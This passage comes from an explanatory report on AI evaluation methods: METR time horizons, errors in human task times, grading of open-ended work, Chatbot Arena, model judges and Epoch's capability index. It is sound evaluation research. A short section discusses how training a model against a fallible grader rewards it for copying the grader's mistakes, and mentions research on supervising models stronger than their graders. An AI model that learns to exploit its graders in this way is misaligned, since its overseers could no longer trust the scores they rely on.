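| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours | about 4 months |
| Update of November 2026 | longer and more open-ended tasks added | GPT-6 Astra, about a working week | 3.6 months |

The four-month doubling time comes from Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). The seven-month doubling time covers the whole period from 2019 to early 2025, and Kwa and colleagues already suspected that growth had accelerated in 2024. The shorter doubling times fit that suspicion, but the tasks changed between versions, which makes exact comparison hard.

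### Does difficulty rise with human time?

A time horizon is a sensible measure of ability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of version 1.1, with results for 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced the logarithm with a flexible curve f, shared by all the models, that could bend wherever the data required:

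log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability. The curve turned out close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task was hardly harder for the models than a two-minute one.

Where a model's success rate is flat across a range of task lengths, a small improvement can look very large. Suppose a model solves 48% of tasks at every length from 2 to 30 minutes, more of the tasks shorter than that, and fewer of the longer ones. Its horizon is just under 2 minutes. If its success rate in that range rises to 52%, its horizon jumps to just over 30 minutes. For this model, going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

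The bend mainly affects models from the era of GPT-4, which has a horizon of about four minutes. The estimates changed substantially for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian also tested their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The curves did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, though for most individual models the difference was within the margin of error.

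They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they rated the language models by α alone, as item-response models do, the ratings matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may thus track ability well even where its units are misleading. But the tasks they analysed take at most about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If it flattened again between one week and one month, horizons would rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability.

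In other fields, the link between human time and difficulty can be weak. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work with questions about videos, which found a low correlation between human time and success, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic assumptions. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Shifting every task's time in the same direction, by the usual difference between people, moved the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

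Random errors matter little because they partly cancel out. If one person's time is typically off by a factor of 2.3, the geometric mean of two people's times is typically off by a factor of 1.8. Across fifty tasks with two attempts each, the overall level of the times is off by only about 9%.

An error shared by all the tasks does not shrink in this way. If METR's contractors were all 2.3 times as fast as typical professionals, the tasks and the horizons would all be 2.3 times as long as measured. But correcting for this would raise every point on the chart by the same amount, log₂ 2.3, so the slope of the line and the doubling time would stay the same.

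Errors in the recorded human times change the doubling time only if they depend on the length of the task. For example, METR's strongest people might tend to do the hardest tasks, so that a typical expert would need 16 hours for a task recorded as 8 hours, while the recorded time for one-minute tasks is right. Progress from tasks recorded as one minute to tasks recorded as eight hours would then cover 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and a doubling time of seven months would become 6.3 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

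METR's average time for a task leaves out failed attempts. Someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed more than ten hours to finish, so METR acknowledges that leaving out these attempts makes tasks seem shorter than they are. METR also believes that its contractors are slower than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs, because the contractors know less of the background. This makes tasks seem longer. Which bias is larger depends on whom the model would replace.

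### The curve and the trend

The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% one, because the formula has only two adjustable numbers for the entire curve. According to METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks. The earlier model had a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7. If it solved a few more of the longest tasks, the best fit might have a 50% horizon of five hours and a lower β of 0.5. Its 80% horizon would then fall from 61 minutes to 44, even though it had not become worse at anything. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

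METR describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought, and chose its simple formula partly because people can understand it. Other formulas fit too. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compared it with a curve on which the chance of success halves with every additional h hours of task length, where h is the 50% horizon. The two methods ranked models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons, but such curves can differ a lot away from the 50% point. With a horizon of four hours, the halving curve gives a 6% chance of success on a 16-hour task, while METR's formula with a β of 0.7 gives 20%.

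Forecasts are even less reliable. Moss fitted four models of progress to the version 1.1 data, and they matched the past equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. Even if the doubling time is constant, the forecast depends heavily on its length. Going from 50 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.6 doublings. Starting in early 2025, that would take until mid-2029 at seven months per doubling, but only until the second half of 2027 at four.

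### Cleaner than real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge and have a result that a program can check. But most jobs involve other people, unstated preferences and goals that change along the way. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes during the task. The average task had 3.2 of these factors, and none had more than eight, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

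For tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But their success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, which is METR's main reason for thinking that the trend extends beyond clean tasks. The comparison provides little evidence about work with messiness scores of 12 or 15, since METR had no such tasks.

Kwa and colleagues made two further checks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has human estimates of difficulty, horizons again grew exponentially, with a shorter doubling time. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, models did about as well as their horizons predicted, provided that the human times came from contractors. The researchers found little evidence that progress was slower on more realistic tasks, but could not rule this out for the work needed to automate programmers' jobs.

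Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph*, argued in a discussion published by Transformer that similar trends on other benchmarks don't settle the matter, because those benchmarks share METR's weaknesses. He said that their tasks are also unrealistic, that annotators guessed many of the human times, and that AI companies train heavily for all of these benchmarks.

Results from actual work suggest that the difference in level is large. METR found that success drops substantially when reviewers judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

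Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI finds in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These METR-style figures are extrapolated from an index of general capability, not measured by METR, and METR's curve is least reliable at 80% success. Part of the gap could also come from whose working time is counted. If the companies count the hours of experienced employees, a factor of 5 to 18 would be unsurprising, leaving a factor of about 2 to 7 of OpenAI's 33 unexplained.

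Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did from June to October, which is harder to reconcile with METR's trend. A constant gap would only delay when models can do a given job, but a growing gap would mean that progress on clean tasks overstates progress at work. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether the gap is constant or growing.

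### The cost of longer tasks

To measure models with horizons of a working week, METR needs many tasks of that length, and people to do them. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks take

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

Collecting two successful human times per task would take about 3,200 hours if every attempt succeeded. That is more than all the human attempts in the first version combined, and about 19 months of full-time work for one person. If half the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in the first version, it would take about 6,400 hours. Tasks that each take a working month would require 16,700 hours even if every attempt succeeded. A single attempt would last a month, which is more than a quarter of the time that models' time horizons now take to double.

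The result would still be imprecise. Suppose a model's true horizon is 32 hours, so that it solves about half of the fifty tasks. The standard error of its success rate is √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points. With a β of 0.7, the success rate near 50% falls by about 17.5 percentage points each time task length doubles, so the standard error of the horizon is 0.4 doublings. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 55 hours. Halving the interval's width, measured in doublings, would take four times as many tasks and 12,800 hours of human work.

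Timing several people on separate parts of a task would be faster, but METR's long tasks are, by definition, hard to split into independent parts, so test makers use estimated times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 have no valid measured time. The share is much higher among the long tasks that matter most for the latest models. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

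*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of office work on a computer, relies on estimated times for all 108 of its tasks. Two annotators each chose a range for a task, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours, and the task's official length is the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If the annotators chose those two ranges for the same task, its official length would be 65 minutes, which is outside both ranges. The estimates are still somewhat informative, since GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes and none of the 17 longest, which run from 163 minutes to six hours. But because it did not reach 50% even on the shortest group, its 50% horizon on this test would be an extrapolation.

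Annotators may also misjudge short and long tasks differently, which would affect the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened on SWE-bench Verified. If the annotators underestimated how long the easier problems take contractors, the difference in length between easy and hard problems would look larger than it is, and the estimated doubling time would be too short.

Timing people on a random sample of the tasks whose lengths were only estimated would take far fewer hours than timing them on all of those tasks. If two people each did the same ten 32-hour tasks and always succeeded, the total would be 640 hours. With the usual differences between people, this would be enough to detect that the estimates were all off by a common factor of about 1.5, but not to correct the estimate for any single task.

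## How can work without a single right answer be graded?

A program can run code and check its output, but it can't check whether other programmers would accept the code into their project. Two results gave METR a reason to look into this difference in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in a randomised trial, often on tasks of about that length. Perhaps automatic tests were giving models credit for work that people couldn't use.

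### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with human review of the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, which computers often store as several characters. METR ran the model's code against tests the original programmers had written for their own solutions, without showing the model those tests.

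The code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±19 points. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand to see whether the project could merge each one (add it to the shared code) without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met this standard, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem found in review | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
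|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Four submissions are a very small sample. If half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, there would still be a 6% chance of finding none among four. METR estimates that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each passing submission, about a third of the time the maintainers took for the whole task. The model's work could therefore save time even if it wasn't usable as it stood. The estimate is rough, and the people who made it had not written the original solutions.

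Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards for documentation and tests, which many smaller projects lack. METR also used a basic scaffold and a model from early 2025. But the problem also appears beyond these 18 tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to a later note on SWE-bench, which concludes that projects would not merge many of the submissions that pass the benchmark's tests.

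Relins and Birks cite METR's comparison because success should be easiest to check in code. A report or a legal analysis can't be checked by running tests, and how much completeness, framing or relevance matters depends on the task and the reader. Evaluators have therefore asked users to vote, paid experts to compare finished work, and written criteria for people or model judges to apply.

### Votes between two answers

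Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, lets anyone enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the site's rapid rise partly to the failure of multiple-choice tests to reflect how people use chatbots.

A model's share of wins depends on its opponents, so the Arena uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model to give each model a rating R. The probability that model A beats model B is

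P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A's rating is 100 points higher than model B's, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64%. A program chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. These ratings also predict results between models that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of the time.

A small rating lead means very little. A model 10 points ahead wins 51.4% of the time, and its lead would reach 1.96 standard errors only after about 4,600 direct votes between the two models. A single rating also can't show that voters prefer one model for code and another for letters.

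Voters respond to presentation as well as content. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the Arena, corrected for this by adding terms for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the rating formula. They estimated the effects of these differences together with the ratings, and length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. If longer answers are better because they cover more of the question, though, the correction removes credit that a model has earned.

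*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well models do on long and consequential tasks. This is a fair description of votes on answers that users can't check themselves, but votes measure more than persuasiveness when users first run the code they asked for.

### Private versions and selective reporting

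Singh and colleagues examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately in one month before the release of Llama 4.

The highest of many scores tends to be too high through luck alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each gets about 1,200 votes against opponents with known ratings. Each rating then has a standard error of about 10 points, and the highest of the 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from ten versions. With about 1,200 votes per version, most of a gain that large must come from real differences between the versions.

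Developers normally choose the best of several versions of a model. If they choose by Arena score, they get the version that the Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best for other purposes. The Arena also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

Some companies also received far more of the Arena's data, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google got 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. To measure how much the data could help, they trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts from the Arena. Its win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture.

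The Arena had also retired 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on older prompts and opponents, so its rating may not be comparable with a newer model's.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena. They recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would let readers see how many versions a company had tried, though the company could still choose the luckiest one.

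### Experts comparing finished work

Expert graders are more likely than users to notice that a summary of a medical record leaves out an allergy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, which come from their own work and include legal briefs and nursing care plans. For each task, a professional also produced a finished piece of work. Other experts in the same occupation compare it with a model's version, without knowing which is which.

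In the first results, from September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. A model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%, because ties count in its favour. If 20% of the comparisons were ties, for example, it would win or tie 60% of the time.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported very different results that same autumn. It consists of 240 complete projects from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

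The choice of work probably explains most of this difference. GDPval's tasks take people about seven hours on average and come with full instructions and reference files. Most ask for documents, spreadsheets or slides. The freelance projects take about 29 hours on average, and many require video, 3D models or technical drawings. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so neither result describes current models. But a model can still match professionals on one of these tests and fall far short of them on the other.

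### Rubrics for code

Experts have to repeat their comparisons for every new model, but they can write down their standards once in a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark that combines rubrics with automatic tests and other checks. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what would make a change good enough to merge.

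Cognition reports that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. If SWE-Bench Pro accepted 20 out of every 100 bad changes, FrontierCode would accept about four. Cognition has an interest in the results, since it sells a coding agent called Devin.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains how the scoring works. A model attempts each task five times and gets the average score. Some criteria are blockers, and an attempt that fails any of them scores zero however well it does on the rest. A model that meets 80% of the weighted criteria on every attempt, but fails a blocker on one of the five, scores

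(80 + 80 + 80 + 80 + 0) / 5 = 64%

A model that always meets 64% of the criteria and never fails a blocker can get the same score as one that usually does better work but sometimes fails a blocker. A maintainer might prefer either model, depending on whether they care more about typical quality or avoiding serious mistakes. Cognition also reports a pass rate, which counts each attempt as a success or a failure.

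FrontierCode 2.0 deliberately leaves its instructions incomplete. This is closer to ordinary work, where a programmer has to learn a project's conventions without a full list of requirements. But it also brings back a problem from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests could reject correct solutions for not meeting unstated requirements. An unstated requirement is fair if a competent newcomer could infer it from the existing code. One way to check this would be to give the tasks to programmers who know the project but did not write the rubric.

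### How far can model judges replace experts?

Model judges can apply a rubric or compare two answers far more cheaply than people can. In an early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of answers to fairly ordinary chatbot questions. Excluding ties, it agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. On GDPval's professional tasks, an automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

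A judge can agree with people fairly often and still have biases that a developer could exploit. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Testers can reduce this bias by asking for a verdict in both orders and counting a win only if the verdicts match.

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues asked the same model to be concise or verbose. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose. Correcting for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6% and brought the benchmark's rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. Such corrections work only for biases that researchers already know about. Messing found that changing the judge or the wording of its prompt can also change the results.

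### Rating philosophical arguments

Experts can disagree about a conclusion and still agree that a particular argument for it is bad. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test judgement on questions that have no accepted answer. It contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and voting systems. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central the point it attacks is to the text, how strong and correct the critique is, and how good it is overall. A model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how close its ratings are to those of one expert.

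One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. A better critique objects to the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral belief. Three experts gave the first critique overall ratings between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts rated the second critique between 0.95 and 1.

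*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula for the size of such an error. With Δ for the difference between the model's rating and the expert's,

loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

"Dead weight" is the share of the critique that is irrelevant, and "single issue" is how closely it keeps to one objection. For the bad critique, Claude Opus 4 was off by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product of centrality and strength, and 1 on correctness. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, compared with an average of 0.242 over the dataset. If the expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the clarity and overall ratings count, because ratings of something the expert couldn't understand are unreliable.

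The formula multiplies centrality by strength because experts divide credit differently between the two. For a critique of approval voting, one expert gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, close to the overall score of 0.35 that both experts gave the critique.

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models ranked critiques of the same text in the same order as the expert, with larger penalties for misordering critiques that the expert rated very differently. The best model, GPT-5, had an average penalty of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Since random ratings get about half the comparisons wrong, GPT-5 got about 23% wrong by this weighted count. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. It lowered the penalty for Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised it for Claude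 Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers suspect that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and code, and it carries over poorly to philosophy.

A model could do well on this dataset partly by recognising writing style rather than judging quality, because most of the weak critiques come from models, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. The main scores also depend on one person's judgement, since Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and the other experts rated far fewer.

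### METR's tests of judgement

METR has started to use tests like this because its automatically scored tasks leave out much of what researchers do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. In September, METR (2026) included the dataset of philosophical arguments among five tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

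In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe research-related abilities as "getting harder to measure". The update also covers judgement. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement tests. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs.

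METR's employees did not consider any of the designs useful. Yet according to the same account, newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar is minimum competence, since a competent design may still not be worth METR's time to run.

These ratings are also predictions, because nobody knows for certain how useful an evaluation is until someone has run it on several models. METR could test its researchers' judgement by running a few of the designs they rejected alongside some they liked. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Progress is much easier to see on tasks that a program can check, where METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1.

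### When the model is better than its grader

Suppose a test scores models by how often they agree with an expert, who picks the better of two arguments 90% of the time. A model that always picks the better argument scores 90%, while a model that has learned to copy the expert's mistakes scores 100%. Training a model to raise its score on such a test would therefore teach it to make the same mistakes as the expert.

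Using more graders helps if they make different mistakes. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if a confident style or a common assumption misleads all three in the same cases, the majority is still right only 90% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues had experts discuss large disagreements, and an expert who had overlooked something could add a new rating. Cooper also rechecked the critiques where her ratings differed most from those of the strongest models. Rechecking in this way can catch an expert's slips, but not mistakes that the expert and the models share. It also makes the reference ratings less independent of the models they are meant to test.

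Graders can also ask for help with parts they find hard to judge. Researchers who study how to supervise stronger models have tested, for example, whether a debate between two models helps a weaker judge find the right answer. They can measure this on questions with known answers, but not directly on philosophical ones. For some work, graders can wait for the outcome. Maintainers can find out within a year whether a code change caused problems, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. But by then, developers may have replaced the model that did the work.

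## Can many test results be combined into one measure of general capability?

A single number for a model's overall capability would be useful to both buyers and researchers. A buyer comparing two models may have dozens of results for each, from exams, coding tasks, games and expert grading, and these rarely all favour the same model. A researcher who wants to know how fast models are improving also has to compare results across different benchmarks, because those that separated the models of 2021 are saturated and most current ones did not exist then.

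### Why a plain average misleads

Suppose model A scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark and 50% on a coding benchmark, while model B scores 60% and 66%. A has the higher average, 65% to 63%. Adding a second coding benchmark, on which each model scores the same as on the first, puts B ahead by 64% to 60%, although neither model has changed. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object that such an average "changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks".

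Saturated tests can also make steady progress seem to slow down, for example when the leading models already score close to 100% on half the tests in an average.

Most models also have scores on only some of the tests, so a weak model tested on easy benchmarks can have a higher average than a strong one tested on hard benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Artificial Analysis avoids such gaps by running every model on the same tests, but its index values from before and after a change of tests are not comparable.

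### Capability, difficulty and slope

Schools face the same problem when students take different exams. According to *AI Measurement Science*, psychologists developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test. Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, applied the idea to language models, treating each benchmark as if it were one exam question. Their formula is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

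score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. C is a latent capability score, a number that is assumed to underlie a model's results on many benchmarks and is inferred from them because it can't be observed directly.

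With α = 1, a model that improves from C = 2 to C = 3 gains very different numbers of points on three benchmarks:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Score at C = 2 | Score at C = 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| D = 3 | 27% | 50% | 23 points |
| D = 8 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4 points |

An average would count the second gain as three times the first, while the formula treats all three as the same improvement.

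A test's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability, also matters. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but models go from failing it to saturating it over a much smaller range of index points.

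The same capability value can correspond to very different scores on different tests. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives GPT-5 mini a capability value of 142. The model scores 78% on a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark connect the two. Take an old benchmark with D = 0 and a new one of unknown difficulty, both with α = 1:

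1. Model X takes only the old test and scores 73%. Since σ(1) = 0.73, its capability is 1.
2. Model Y scores 88% on the old test, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the new one, which is what the formula gives for a model one unit below the difficulty. The new test therefore has D = 3.
3. Model Z takes only the new test and scores 73%, one unit above the difficulty, so its capability is 4.

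Z is three units ahead of X, although they have no test in common. The comparison depends entirely on Y. If Y had scored 92% on the old test instead of 88%, its capability would be 2.44, and the new test and Z would also move up by 0.44.

A real fit uses many such links. Ho and colleagues used a program to adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. They left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

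Researchers have to choose the scale's zero and unit, as with temperature, because the test scores don't determine them. Adding 100 to every C and D leaves each difference C − D unchanged, and multiplying every C and D by ten while dividing every slope by ten also gives the same predictions. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Since the zero is arbitrary, a score of 160 does not mean a model is twice as capable as one at 80.

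Scores near 0% or 100% give imprecise estimates of a model's capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a model scoring 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would have a capability score of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while one scoring 95% would have a capability score of 176, give or take 4. The difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is also hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because nearly all the available scores on them are close to zero.

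In November 2026, Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability and allows direct comparisons between language models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). A perfect score would correspond to infinite capability, so Epoch changes any score of 100% to 99.9% before fitting the model. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% puts capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99% puts it 22 points above. A language model's other results limit the effect of this choice, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that it still matters.

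### What the combined scale shows

The formula contains no dates, yet the leading models' capabilities rose roughly in a straight line over time. Ho and colleagues estimate the rate at 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), so a year's rise is about the difference from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

They also estimated how much better training methods have become. Within a family of models trained the same way, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

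C = k × log F + b

Better methods raise b, so the same compute produces a more capable model. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, and b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very uncertain because the exponent divides by k, which is small. The central estimate is 4 with the k from Llama 2 and 20 with the k from Llama 3.1, and the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50.

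A third use is to detect a sudden acceleration, which might happen if AI began to automate AI research. In simulated data, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise a 50% probability of acceleration only to 72%.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

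On real data, the method of Ho and colleagues estimated that the pace of progress changed in April 2024, rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for an alarm. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* used data going back to December 2021 and found a similar change, from about 8 index points a year to about 15, but advised caution about the estimates from before 2023.

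Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully in April. It compared eight possible curves, including a straight line, an exponential and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. They did this for four measures of progress:

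| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Acceleration |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | Acceleration |
| Index built from several mathematics benchmarks | Acceleration |
| Index built from WeirdML V2 | No acceleration |

The pair of lines predicted best on the first three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

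On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test for a break in the trend could easily have missed one.

The acceleration in three of the four measures is only limited confirmation. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, the hardest problems from MATH and the practice competition problems, all of which also count towards the general index. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. They are good evidence that progress in those fields sped up, but they provide little evidence about work that is harder to check.

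The pace has not slowed since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, 24 points above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. At a rate of 15 points a year, the gain over that period would have been about 19 points.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics of capability scales reply that nothing in the data makes these steps equal. The objection can be put exactly. With α = 1, let G = e^C and H = e^D. The formula then becomes

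score = G/(G + H)

It predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, but the distances between models are completely different:

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| G | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 54.6 |

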